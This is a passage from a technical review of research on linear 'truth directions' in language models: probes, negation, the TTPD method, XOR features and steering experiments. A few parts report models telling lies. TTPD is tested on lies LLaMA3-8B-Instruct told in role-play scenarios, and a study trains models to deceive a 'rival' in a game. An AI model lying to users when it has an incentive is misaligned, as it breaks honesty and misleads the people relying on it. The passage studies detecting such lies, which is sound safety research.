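A small calculation shows what this implies for training. It is an illustration with invented strengths, not a measurement. Let the model represent truth along a direction t with strength a, and association along a direction s with strength b. Both are unit vectors, and they are at right angles. With T = ±1 for truth and A = ±1 for association, as before, the activation of a statement is

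h = aT t + bA s.

In affirmative sentences A = T, so true statements average a t + b s and false ones average the negative of that. The mass-mean direction is the difference between the two averages, 2(a t + b s), and the score it gives any statement is

θ · h = 2(a²T + b²A).

In negated sentences A = −T, so the score becomes 2(a² − b²)T. As with the weights α and β earlier, the probe classifies these sentences correctly if a > b, performs at chance if a = b and gives reversed answers if a < b. But the strengths are squared here, so association has a large effect even when it is only modestly stronger than truth.

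Now let a share q of the training sentences be negated, with half of each kind true. Association then has an average of 1 − 2q among true statements and −(1 − 2q) among false ones. The direction becomes 2(a t + (1 − 2q)b s), and the scores are

affirmative: 2[a² + (1 − 2q)b²]T

negated: 2[a² − (1 − 2q)b²]T.

The table gives both scores for true statements when association is twice as strong as truth (b = 2a), in units of 2a².

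| Negated share q | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −3 |
| 0.03 | 4.76 | −2.76 |
| 0.25 | 3 | −1 |
| 0.375 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.625 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | −3 | 5 |

The inversion ends only when negated sentences make up more than 37.5% of the training data. The 3% share in Levinstein and Herrmann's experiment has almost no effect. At 50%, the association term is zero for any value of b. Above 62.5%, the probe starts to invert its labels for affirmative sentences.

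However, an even mixture lowers the score for true affirmative sentences from 5 to 1, because association was helping with those sentences. With noisy activations, a smaller gap between true and false would cause more mistakes, so someone who cares only about affirmative sentences may get better results by leaving out the negations.

The exact thresholds apply only to the mass-mean probe. Logistic regression, trained for long enough on data that a linear boundary can separate, converges to the boundary with the widest margin. In this idealized picture, that boundary depends on truth alone once all four combinations of polarity and association appear in the training data, in any proportion. Noise and penalties on large weights would make the proportions matter again. The difference between the two methods may partly explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's neural networks rose above 50% with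 so few negations, when a mass-mean probe with b = 2a would have stayed inverted.

The same two numbers also describe the angle between the axes in the visualizations. The direction from false to true is a t + b s for affirmative sentences and a t − b s for negated ones, and the cosine of the angle between them is

(a² − b²) / (a² + b²).

The axes point in opposite directions (cosine −1) when a is zero, are perpendicular (cosine 0) when a = b, and point the same way (cosine 1) when b is zero. On this reading, the axes rotate in LLaMA-2-13B because truth grows relative to association from layer to layer. In 2024, other researchers applied the same idea to real activations, using regression to fit a general truth direction and a polarity-sensitive one.

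Jayabahu found examples of both a > b and a < b in a game where a model should tell an ally the value of a secret bit and tell a rival the opposite. The prescribed answer matches the true value with allies and is its opposite with rivals, much as truth and association are opposed in negated sentences. For a Gemma-2-9B model trained to play the game, last-layer probes fitted only on conversations with allies had an average AUROC for truth of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. The averages were 0.815 and 0.969 for two other trained models, which gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit. Probes fitted on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 for all three models, but they had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu did not compare probes trained on equal numbers.

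### Transfer between datasets

Training set size is also a possible confound in the cities experiments, since adding neg_cities doubles the number of sentences. Another 1,496 affirmative sentences are very unlikely to have improved the probe's performance on negated sentences as much, but training a probe on 748 sentences of each kind would have been a cleaner comparison.

In the 2023 experiments on LLaMA-13B, Marks and Tegmark trained three kinds of probe on cities and neg_cities together. Average accuracy across the test sets was 73% for logistic regression, 84% for CCS and 86% for the mass-mean probe. Levinstein and Herrmann had also paired each sentence with its negation, but their CCS probes never exceeded 57%. CCS can therefore work with such pairs, but because the two studies used different models, layers and sentences, the comparison does not show which of these differences made it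 work.

Probes sometimes transferred very well between topics. Those trained only on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on the Spanish vocabulary sentences, whichever training method Marks and Tegmark used. Word associations cannot easily explain this, because "eighty-one" is no more closely associated with "fifty-four" in a true comparison than in a false one.

The LLaMA-2 experiments show more clearly what the opposites contribute. Adding neg_cities to cities improved average transfer, largely because probes did better on other negated sentences, about Spanish words. At 13B, it usually made probes slightly worse on other affirmative sets, as the a and b calculation predicts. Adding smaller_than to larger_than also improved results on datasets with different topics and sentence structures.

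The gain from smaller_than is better evidence for the favored hypothesis, a shared truth feature, than the gain from neg_cities. If the model had separate truth features for affirmative and negated sentences, a probe trained on both kinds of sentence would pick up both features, so it would also improve on negated Spanish sentences, as Marks and Tegmark found. The gain from smaller_than is harder to explain without a shared feature. Removing a misleading signal about the size of numbers should help with sentences that make no comparison, but learning the word "smaller" or a feature for the truth of comparisons should not.

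A probe could also succeed on mixed polarity even if the model doesn't represent truth. In the four-cell table, truth is just association, with the sign reversed when the statement contains "not". A model could compute this combination to predict text after "not", and a probe trained on cities and neg_cities might then find association corrected for negation. The best evidence against this explanation again comes from the number sets, because probes trained on them transfer to sentences about vocabulary.

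The compound statements are a weaker test than they look. A probe that only added up associations would misclassify them only if its cutoff were misplaced, and Marks and Tegmark prevent this by subtracting each dataset's mean and setting the cutoff at zero. Suppose the probe gives +1 for each pair of names that belong together and −1 for each pair that do not. True conjunctions score 2 and false ones score 0 or −2. The average over the whole dataset is about 0.83, so only the true ones are above zero after centering. True disjunctions score 2 or 0 and false ones score −2, with an overall average of about −0.83, so again only the true ones are above zero. The probe would be 100% accurate on both datasets.

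That assumes the model adds the two association signals at the end of the sentence, which it may not do. In practice, probes transferred poorly to and from the disjunctions, for reasons that remain unclear, so no probe's results were as clean as those of the imaginary one.

### Changing the model's answers

A probe may predict truth from a signal that the model never uses. Marks and Tegmark therefore tested whether adding their directions to the activations changed the model's answers. Each prompt contained a few sentences about Spanish words, each labeled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a new sentence for the model to label. While the model processed the new sentence, they added the truth direction θ to the activations over its last word and period if the sentence was false, and subtracted θ if it was true. All the test sentences came from sp_en_trans, so directions learned from cities or numbers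 were tested on a new topic.

The measure starts from D, the average of p(TRUE) − p(FALSE), where each p is the probability that the model gives to that label. Let D_true and D_false be its values for true and false sentences without any intervention, and let a star mark the value after one. The normalized effects are

false to true: (D*_false − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

true to false: (D_true − D*_true) / (D_true − D_false).

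An effect of 0 means that nothing changed. An effect of 1 means that the model labels false sentences TRUE as confidently as it normally does true ones, or the reverse. In the 2023 results for LLaMA-13B, D_false was −0.45 and D_true was 0.55, a gap of 1, so each effect equals the change in D. The mass-mean direction from cities and neg_cities raised −0.45 to 0.43, an effect of 0.88. In the other direction, it lowered 0.55 to −0.79, an effect of 1.34, so the model was more confident about the wrong label than it normally was about the right one.

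The revised experiments on LLaMA-2-13B gave these effects for mass-mean directions:

| Training data | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|
| cities | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| cities + neg_cities | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| larger_than | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| larger_than + smaller_than | 0.26 | 0.53 |

Adding the negated city sentences slightly strengthened an already strong probe direction. Adding the "smaller than" sentences cut the effect by almost two thirds in one direction and by a third in the other, although it had improved the probe's classification on other datasets.

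To test whether such vectors only push the model towards the word TRUE, Marks and Tegmark added them, in their 2023 experiments, over the last two tokens of other sentences in the prompt. This had no effect on the label, so the vectors must alter something about the particular sentence.

Their control for text probability is less reassuring. They report that directions trained on likely and unlikely text had small and inconsistent effects, but for the mass-mean version this holds only for true sentences, where p(FALSE) − p(TRUE) reached 0.19 after the intervention, compared with 0.77 for the direction from cities. For false sentences, p(TRUE) − p(FALSE) reached 0.23, almost the same as the 0.25 for cities. These 2023 figures use whichever multiple of each vector worked best, which may have made the weaker directions look more effective than they were.

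### Why a better classifier can have less effect

Classifying with a direction is different from adding it to an activation. Ignoring noise helps a classifier, but the effect of adding a vector depends on how the model's later layers respond to it.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured the difference in three newer models. They constructed a series of directions from a version of Σ⁻¹θ, which corrects for noise, to the plain mean difference θ. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, the direction that best separated true from false answers shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did. Correcting for noise gives the weights components that help to cancel it. These components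 improve the score, but when one adds the weights to an activation, part of the change is along those components instead of θ.

A theorem from EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, gives another reason to prefer the mean difference. If a linear classifier for truth does better on the training labels than a constant guess, its weights must have a positive dot product with the mean difference, so adding the mean difference always raises its output. Adding a vector in any other direction would lower the output of some classifier that meets the same condition. The mean difference is therefore the safest choice when we don't know which linear classifier, if any, the model uses internally for truth.

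Both arguments help explain why mass-mean directions had more effect than logistic regression directions. In LLaMA-13B, subtracting the logistic regression direction trained on cities left the model about equally likely to label true sentences true or false, while subtracting the mass-mean direction made it label most of them false. But neither argument explains the fall after adding smaller_than, because both directions in that comparison are mean differences. The theorem guarantees only that the effect has the right sign on data like the training data. It doesn't guarantee the size of the effect, or any effect on Spanish vocabulary when the training data consists of numbers.

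The a and b calculation does not account for it either. It assumes that mixing in the opposites leaves the truth part of the mean difference unchanged and removes only the part that reverses. If the model's answers responded in proportion to the added vector, a fall from 0.71 to 0.26 would mean that the reversing part had produced more than half the effect. That is possible, but the reversing feature for comparisons is presumably something like which number is larger, and it is hard to see why this would change the model's answer about a Spanish word. For cities, removing the reversing part slightly increased the effect. Two features with fixed strengths seem too few to explain all four rows of the table.

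Later work also found that a direction can detect truth well but have little influence on the model. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) extracted one direction that separated true from false across many kinds of data and 14 that each worked on only one kind. They added these to Llama-3.1-8B as it compared right and wrong answers to factual questions. The specialized directions increased the model's preference for the right answer by 0.05 on average (in log-probability), and the general one reduced it by 0.07. These effects are small, and the general direction may have been less suitable for factual questions because it had also been fitted to cases where a model flatters its user. Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may be a blend of specialized ones that is useful to a probe but that the model itself doesn't use. Training on larger_than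 and smaller_than together could have produced a similar blend.

A large effect from one direction also doesn't rule out other truth directions. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) used the cities sentences and two other datasets to search for vectors that flip a model's yes-or-no verdicts. In Qwen2.5-7B they found five at right angles to one another, and random mixtures of the five flipped 100% of the answers. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the rate fell from 100% with one or two vectors to 27% with five. They optimized the vectors to flip answers and added them at every token, so some may simply favor "Yes" or "No". Marks and Tegmark's control with other sentences was designed to rule out that possibility in their own experiment.

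### Limits that Marks and Tegmark acknowledge

Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, so they cannot distinguish truth from being commonly believed or easy to verify. Pairing sentences with their negations does not solve this, because common belief matches truth in both sets. If most people believe that Paris is in France, most people also believe that Paris is not in Australia. When the two sets are mixed evenly, the difference between the means for true and false statements therefore still includes any effect of common belief.

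They also looked only for a direction and left the cutoff to later work, because many of their training sets did not determine where it should be. In an experiment, researchers can avoid this problem by subtracting the mean of each test set, since they know that half the sentences are true and that all have the same form. This does not work for checking a single sentence from a chatbot, because there is no test set to average.

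The 2023 results came mainly from one model, and the revision added two other sizes from the same family. Marks and Tegmark are also tentative about which of their three hypotheses is right. They say the evidence suggests a single truth feature accompanied by others that reverse, but that uncertainty remains.

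## 2024: a general truth direction and a polarity-sensitive one

Marks and Tegmark suspected that a model has one truth feature alongside others that match truth in some datasets and oppose it in others. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, reduced this idea to two directions. One separates true from false statements in the same way whether or not they contain "not". The other also separates them, but its sign flips between affirmative and negated statements. They found both directions in LLaMA2-13B, LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, and used the general one to build a probe called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction). TTPD was 94% accurate on simple factual statements, and also on lies that a model told in realistic scenarios.

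The word "universal" in the title refers to this pattern, which appeared in every model family tested. The vectors differ between models, so each model needs its own probe.

### Four kinds of statement, two directions

For a statement with activation h, let μ be the average activation of statements with the same topic and polarity. The model is

h − μ ≈ τ t_G + τp t_P

Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. (They are the T and P of the earlier formulas.) The vector t_G is the general truth direction and t_P is the polarity-sensitive one. There are four cases:

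| Statement | τ | p | τp | Predicted h − μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | +1 | t_G + t_P |
| Paris is in Australia. | −1 | +1 | −1 | −(t_G + t_P) |
| Paris is not in Australia. | +1 | −1 | −1 | t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | +1 | −(t_G − t_P) |

So the truth direction for affirmative statements is t_G + t_P, and for negated statements it is t_G − t_P. If a probe points along t_G + t_P, the score it gives a negated statement is

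(t_G + t_P) · τ(t_G − t_P) = τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²),

where |t| is the length of t. This is the a² − b² rule again, except that the two directions no longer have to be at right angles, because the cross terms cancel. The probe works on negated statements if t_G is longer than t_P, and it ranks them backwards if t_P is longer.

The τp column is identical to association, so t_P can be interpreted in two ways. It may be an association feature, which a model could compute while ignoring "not", or the model may work out whether the statement is true and then flip the sign if the statement is negated. Both interpretations give the same four numbers, so a good fit to such sentences doesn't favor either.

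### The two directions in a small model

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) tested this account in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model, by writing each fact in all four forms. The truth directions for affirmative and negated statements had a cosine of −0.415, so they pointed in partly opposite directions. If the two directions are equally long, t_P must be about 1.6 times as long as t_G, and a probe for affirmative statements should tend to score false negated statements above true ones. On held-out facts, the affirmative probe did so, with an AUROC of 0.981 for affirmative statements and 0.079 for negated ones. The general direction had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated statements, slightly better than the 0.921 from reversing the sign of the affirmative probe.

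The model also implies that affirmative statements alone should show only one direction, because t_G and t_P always appear in them as the sum t_G + t_P. Vicidomini's results fit this too. On 45 pairs of affirmative statements, a classifier using the two leading directions of difference between true and false had an AUROC of 0.931, compared with 0.938 for the leading direction alone.

Vicidomini then pooled affirmative and negated pairs and, without using polarity labels, looked for the direction along which true and false statements differed most. This direction had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G. Vicidomini presents this as an unsupervised way to find the polarity-sensitive direction, but it also shows that methods that look for the most prominent difference can fail to find a good truth probe. The difference between the members of a pair is 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative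 statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. If t_G and t_P are at right angles, the direction of largest difference in an even mixture is the longer of the two. In this model that was t_P, which ranks affirmative statements correctly and negated ones backwards, so it would be close to useless as a truth probe on the mixture.

### Fitting the directions

Bürger and colleagues estimate t_G and t_P by least squares, choosing the two vectors that minimize the total squared distance between the centered activations and the model's predictions.

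Centering matters because a sentence about a Spanish word has a very different activation from a sentence about a city, whether or not either is true. Subtracting a separate average for each polarity also removes any constant shift that "not" produces. For this to work well, half the statements in each set should be true. If the affirmative set were balanced but three quarters of the negated statements were true, the fitted t_G would contain a small amount of t_P.

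With equal numbers of all four kinds of statement, the solution is

t_G = ¼[(m_AT − m_AF) + (m_NT − m_NF)]

t_P = ¼[(m_AT − m_AF) − (m_NT − m_NF)],

where m_AT is the average activation of affirmative true statements, m_NF that of negated false ones, and so on. In this balanced case, t_G points in the same direction as a mass-mean probe trained on the same data.

When the training data has unequal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, a mass-mean direction includes some of t_P. In the earlier example, with association twice as strong as truth, it still ranked negated statements backwards when they made up a quarter of the data. Regression instead assigns whatever reverses with polarity to t_P, which keeps it out of t_G as long as the data includes both affirmative and negated statements.

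An uneven mix of affirmative and negated statements makes the estimate of t_G noisier. For a fixed number of statements, a share q of them negated, the variance of the estimate is proportional to 1/[4q(1 − q)]. This factor is 1 for an even mix and rises to only 1.33 when a quarter of the statements are negated, but it is 8.6 when 3% are, roughly the share in Levinstein and Herrmann's experiment. When none are negated, the formula has no finite value, because affirmative statements determine only the sum of the two directions. TTPD therefore needs true and false statements of both polarities, but it can tolerate a moderate imbalance between the polarities.

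### Choosing the layer

The directions also depend on the layer. Bürger and colleagues picked the layer where true and false statements were furthest apart compared with the spread inside each group. Poulis and colleagues write this ratio as

R = (|μ_true − μ|² + |μ_false − μ|²) / (Var_true + Var_false),

where μ_true and μ_false are the average activations of true and false statements, μ is the overall average, and the variances measure the spread within each group. For LLaMA3-8B, sciai-lab's *Truth is Universal*, the code that accompanies the paper, reads layer 12 of 32.

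This rule is sensible for finding a layer where true and false statements separate, but it doesn't favor layers where they separate along the general direction. The difference between the mean activations for true and false statements is 2(t_G + t_P) in an affirmative dataset and 2(t_G − t_P) in a negated one. The squared lengths of these differences average 4(|t_G|² + |t_P|²), which weights the two directions equally. A layer with a strong t_P and a very weak t_G could therefore have a high ratio.

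At layer 12 of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Poulis and colleagues found that t_G and t_P each explained about a third of the truth-related variance, which leaves about a third outside the plane spanned by the two directions. They regard this plane as a transitional stage in the model's processing.

### How TTPD classifies a statement

TTPD uses t_G but not t_P. It combines t_G with a third direction, d, which indicates polarity itself. The difference is that d separates negated from affirmative statements regardless of whether they are true, while the sign along t_P depends on both. Training has four steps:

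1. Center the training activations by topic and polarity, and fit t_G and t_P by least squares.
2. Return to the activations without that centering, which had removed the effect of "not", and train a logistic regression to distinguish affirmative from negated statements. Its weights give d.
3. Compute two numbers for each training statement, t_G · h and d · h. These are its coordinates in a plane.
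4. Train a second logistic regression to predict truth from the two coordinates.

TTPD's final classifier uses only a new statement's two coordinates, so it can score a single sentence without averaging over a test set. This addresses the problem with cutoffs that Marks and Tegmark left open.

An example with invented numbers shows what d contributes. Suppose that "not" lowers every statement's coordinate along t_G by 2, from 3 to 1 for true statements and from 1 to −1 for false ones. No single cutoff on t_G separates true from false, because false affirmative statements and true negated ones both have a coordinate of 1. If the coordinate along d is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones, subtracting it from the t_G coordinate gives 2 for every true statement and 0 for every false one, so a cutoff of 1 separates them.

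The polarity coordinate can correct a shift of this kind but not a reversal. Reversing the scores of negated statements would require multiplying by polarity, and a linear classifier can only add a weighted polarity term. Only t_G therefore protects against inverted separation.

The final score is w₁(t_G · h) + w₂(d · h) + c, so TTPD is still a linear probe, with the direction w₁t_G + w₂d. Once its two directions are found, TTPD fits only two weights and a cutoff, whereas an ordinary probe on LLaMA3-8B fits 4,096 weights to the truth labels. TTPD therefore has far fewer ways to fit accidental patterns in the training sentences.

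Leaving out t_P discards information that could help separate true statements from false ones. If we knew the polarity of every statement, we could use t_G + t_P for affirmative statements and t_G − t_P for negated ones. With the two directions at right angles, this would increase the squared length of the gap between true and false from 4|t_G|² to 4(|t_G|² + |t_P|²). The gain would be large in Vicidomini's small model, where t_P is the longer of the two. But it would require a reliable way to identify polarity, and a mistake could reverse the probe's answer. Checking for the word "not" isn't enough, because "Paris lies outside Australia" works like a negation without it, and many sentences in a conversation are neither clearly affirmative nor clearly negated. A forum summary of *Truth is Universal* lists as an open problem how to estimate from the activations whether the model treats a statement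 as affirmative, negated or neither.

### Results on unseen topics and on lies

Bürger and colleagues tested TTPD on affirmative and negated sentences about topics absent from its training data, and report 94% accuracy for simple factual statements. A probe trained on affirmative statements can fall below 50% on negated ones, so this result is strong evidence that t_G avoids that failure.

The test on lies used 52 scenarios from *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2024), which counts a false output as a lie if the model has an incentive to produce it and demonstrably knows the truth. LLaMA3-8B-Instruct replied to each scenario, and Bürger sorted the replies by hand into honest ones and lies. The probes, trained on short factual sentences, then had to tell the two apart.

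| Probe | Accuracy on the scenarios |
|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.8 ± 1.5% |
| Logistic regression | 79 ± 8% |
| CCS | 73 ± 12% |

The TTPD figure comes from Bürger and colleagues' conference slides and matches the 94% in the final abstract. The other two figures come from the July 2024 forum summary, where TTPD has 95 ± 2%. In what appears to be an older abstract, Bürger and colleagues report only 82%, for a classifier that they describe as learning the general truth direction, without mentioning a separate polarity direction. Adding the polarity direction may explain part of the improvement, but the test could also have changed between versions.

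Logistic regression can also learn from a mixture of affirmative and negated sentences, but the direction it learns transfers less well, so transfer evidently depends on the training method as well as the data. Logistic regression adjusts its weights to cancel noise in the training sentences, and the noise in a role-played conversation is probably different. The much larger spread for logistic regression, 8 points compared with 1.5, would fit this explanation.

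The 94% is less certain than the quoted ± 1.5. With one reply per scenario, 94% means 49 correct out of 52. Random variation in which scenarios were tested would alone give a standard error of about 3.3 points, so the quoted range cannot include it. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 84% to 98%, which is still well above chance and probably above logistic regression. The labels also depend on one person's judgment of what counts as a lie.

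### Compound statements and German

Bürger and colleagues also tested TTPD on German translations, conjunctions and disjunctions, none of which were in the training data. The translations are a useful test because they change nearly every token but keep the meaning. TTPD was less accurate on compound statements than on simple ones.

The two-direction model gives little basis for predicting results on compound statements, because it has no value of p for a statement with "and" or "or". If t_G is general, true and false compound statements should still separate along it. But the classifier behind d learned to distinguish short sentences with "not" from short sentences without it, so a sentence that begins "It is the case either that" might fall anywhere along d. This would shift the scores of all such statements up or down together, which would lower accuracy without harming the ranking. An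 AUROC for each form would show whether the cutoff or t_G caused any loss of accuracy.

Other evidence suggests that the activations do contain the information. In *CCS on compound sentences*, an informal experiment with Llama 2 70B on questions and answers about common misconceptions, logistic regression trained on conjunctions classified conjunctions with 97.4% accuracy. CCS reached 61.7% when trained on conjunctions and 74.8% when trained on simple statements. So a linear probe trained with labels can find a direction that works for conjunctions, at least in that model. TTPD's lower scores may therefore arise because what it learns from simple sentences transfers poorly, and adding compound statements to the training data might help. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* examined further logical forms in 2025, but did not use TTPD.

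### Models that represent the exclusive-or of arbitrary features

The main theoretical doubt about t_G comes from work from half a year earlier. The exclusive-or (XOR) of two yes/no features is true when exactly one of them holds. The polarity-sensitive direction represents the XOR of truth and negation, because true affirmative statements and false negated ones fall on its positive side.

No weighted sum of two features can reproduce their XOR, for the same reason that no weighted sum of association and polarity can give truth. A model that represents two features along two directions therefore needs another direction for their XOR. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had claimed that models represent XORs even when they have no obvious use for them, although one would expect a model to use the extra capacity only when the XOR is useful. Marks (2024) set out to disprove Shah's claim in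 *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* but ended up confirming it.

Marks took statements about cities, along with their negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. At layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B, a linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether a statement either began with "Alice:" or contained "not", but not both (the XOR of the two features). It is hard to see how this combination would be useful to a model. The high dimension of the activations doesn't explain the result, because when Marks shuffled the model's weights, probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" separately but scored no better than 75% on the XOR. A probe that only detects whether at least one of the two is present would also score 75%, since it gives the right answer in three of the four cases.

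This matters for probes when a feature never varies in the training data. Suppose every training sentence is in English. Then "true" and "true XOR French" have the same value for every sentence, and a probe will learn a mixture of their two directions. If the directions are equally strong, the two signals will cancel on French sentences and the probe will perform at chance. The word "not" would be one example, but any feature held constant during training could cause the same failure once it changed.

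In practice, probes often transfer quite well, so this account can't be complete. Marks's truth probe worked on "Bob:" statements after training on "Alice:" ones, though transfer from affirmative to negated statements was much worse. One explanation is that the XOR directions are usually weak, and a weak component that reverses doesn't change how a probe ranks statements. In Marks's activations, the word "not" lay along the direction of greatest variation and "Alice" along the third, while their XOR was visible only from the sixth onward.

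In a reply to *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, one reader suggested that the XOR of truth and negation could be strong because a model may need to XOR other features with "not" to handle the word. Marks agreed that a model might have learned to do this routinely. Another reader proposed that many other XORs are by-products. If a model computes one feature slightly differently when another is present, perhaps because both compete for the same attention heads, a probe can detect an XOR that the model never uses. Such accidental signals should be small. A third reader, who combined "Alice" with the sentiment of Amazon reviews in a different model, got at least 90% accuracy on each feature and at most 75% on their XOR, so the effect may not be as general as Marks's results suggest.

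The same discussion revealed a problem with measuring inverted separation. Some probes on the shuffled model scored below 50%, although the model had no truth signal for them to reverse. The way Marks split the data probably caused this. In the full set, sentences that mention India are as often true as false. If by chance more of the true ones land in the training set, more of the false ones are left for the test set, so a probe that learns to associate India with true statements will do worse than chance. Testing on a topic absent from the training set, as Bürger and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

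### Could the general direction reverse as well?

The training data for TTPD varies polarity, so the fit can separate t_P from t_G. A reader of the forum summary applied Marks's finding to t_G, suggesting that it might itself be a blend of other features, such as "true XOR French". If so, TTPD could fail when the language changes, as earlier probes failed when "not" was added.

The algebra is the same as before. Let f be a feature that is +1 in all the training data, and suppose that the general part of the activation is τu + τf v for two directions u and v. Training finds t_G = u + v. When f changes to −1, the score along t_G becomes τ(|u|² − |v|²). This has the same sign as τ only if u is longer than v, which cannot be determined from the training data.

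In reply, Bürger conceded that the paper could not exclude this possibility, since nobody can test every change in the data. But he noted that t_G was trained on simple statements about a few topics, all ending in a period, and had transferred reasonably well to new topics, new types of statement, realistic lies and sentences ending in other marks, such as an exclamation point. He considered the lies an especially large change. He agreed that it would take many more tests to be confident that t_G is an elementary feature, and added that such features may not exist.

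This reply seems adequate for TTPD as a lie detector but weaker as support for the word "universal". A detector only has to keep its sign on the kinds of statement it will be used on, and each successful test rules out a strong reversing feature for one change in the kind of statement. The test on German translations, for example, is directly relevant to the worry about French. But a successful test shows only that v is shorter than u, not that v is zero, and a mixture could pass several tests and fail the next. Ying and colleagues later argued that models have truth directions at many levels of generality.

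The objection can also guide the choice of training data. If f varies evenly and independently of truth and polarity, its contribution v cancels out, as association does in an even mixture of polarities. This works even if nobody has labelled f or thought of it, which is a reason to train on many languages, styles and sentence types as well as on both polarities. The method fails for features that researchers cannot easily vary while keeping the labels reliable, such as whether a statement is commonly believed.

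The reader's other example was a direction for "true and at the end of a sentence". Away from the end of a sentence, its signal would disappear rather than reverse, so the AUROC would go to 0.5 rather than 0. This problem would not show up as long as TTPD read the final token of a short statement. The TTPD paper named longer contexts as an open problem, and another commenter asked whether the two directions would persist in a more complex prompt. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that truth probes transferred well between short conversations that ended with a lie, but poorly to longer ones in which the lie came earlier.

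## 2025: stronger models, compound statements and questions

Levinstein and Herrmann attributed probes' failures on statements containing "not" to the probes themselves, but Bao and colleagues attributed them to the language models in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025). They found that probes trained on affirmative statements generalized better to negated ones in more capable models, and that probes trained on simple statements transferred to compound statements and to questions with answers. However, for negated and compound statements they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a very lenient standard because random guessing scores 0.5.

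### Negated statements in eight models

Bao and colleagues used the six topics on which Bürger and colleagues had trained TTPD: cities, Spanish words, chemical symbols, classes of animals, inventors' home countries and assorted scientific facts. For each topic, they trained four kinds of probe on the affirmative statements and tested them on the same statements with "not" added. Three were linear: logistic regression, the mass-mean probe and a support vector machine, which uses the boundary with the widest margin between true and false statements. The fourth was a small neural network like Azaria and Mitchell's.

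| Model | Topics with an AUROC above 0.5 on negated statements |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

From the chat version of Llama-2-13B upward, the four probes performed about equally well. Bao and colleagues argue that if even a simple classifier can separate true from false, the model must already have separated them. They conclude that probes' failures on negation come from inconsistency in the model, and that simple probes are enough to find a truth direction where one exists.

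The first half of this conclusion fits the two-direction account. A probe trained on affirmative statements points along t_G + t_P, and its predictions invert on negated statements if the model's polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, is longer than its general direction, t_G. Replacing logistic regression with a neural network would not change those lengths.

But a failure on the negation test doesn't show that the model has no general truth direction. In Vicidomini's small model, the affirmative probe ranked false negated statements above true ones, yet the general direction, fitted on both affirmative and negated statements, ranked them well. The same might be true of Llama-2-7B, but checking would require training on both kinds of statement and testing on an unseen topic. The negation test used only affirmative training data, so it measures which of the two directions is stronger and gives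 little evidence about whether the weaker one exists.

### How much a pass is worth

A topic counts as a pass whether its AUROC is 0.51 or 0.99. An AUROC of 0.51 would be useless in practice and could easily be luck. The animal topic has 164 statements, so the AUROC of a probe that performed at chance would have a standard error of about 0.045. Bao and colleagues averaged three runs, but the runs shared the same training data, so they don't measure this variation.

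If each topic were a coin toss, a model would pass four or more of the six about a third of the time, all six once in 64 times, and none once in 64 times. The results at the two ends of the table are therefore the most informative. Llama-2-7B's six failures suggest real inversion, because a probe that had learned nothing should have passed about half the topics. The scores of four are harder to interpret, although several models got that score, including Mistral-7B, which also scored barely above 0.5 on the scientific facts.

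The choice of layer is another difficulty. Bao and colleagues chose each model's layer by the ratio of separation to spread that Bürger and colleagues had used. For Llama-2-7B, this ratio had a clear peak only for Spanish words, so it gave little reason to choose that layer for the other five topics. Poulis and colleagues computed the ratio for their own tasks and found that it peaked at different layers for different tasks. Bao and colleagues read both versions of Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12 or 13. That is about where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong in the instruction-tuned version, and where a probe trained on affirmative statements could be expected to pass on some topics and fail on others. A few layers later, the affirmative-trained probe that Poulis and colleagues tested ranked negated city sentences well. The inconsistency might therefore be specific to the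 layer Bao and colleagues chose, rather than a property of the whole model.

Older results don't all show the same trend with capability. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares published probe accuracies with what a classifier can achieve from the wording alone. The published figures include these, from Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean probes:

| Training set → test set | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B | Wording alone |
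|---|---|---|---|
| larger_than → smaller_than | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| cities → neg_cities | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The larger model does better on number comparisons, as Bao and colleagues would predict, but worse on cities, where it falls below chance. Marks and Tegmark chose a layer for each model separately, so an unlucky choice for the 70B model could explain its result on cities. An unlucky choice could also explain a failure in a small model.

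The last column shows how easily inversion arises without any representation of truth. Garg trained classifiers on short sequences of words and letters. One learned from the spelled-out numbers which sentences in larger_than were true, then got every sentence in smaller_than wrong.

### A model with random weights

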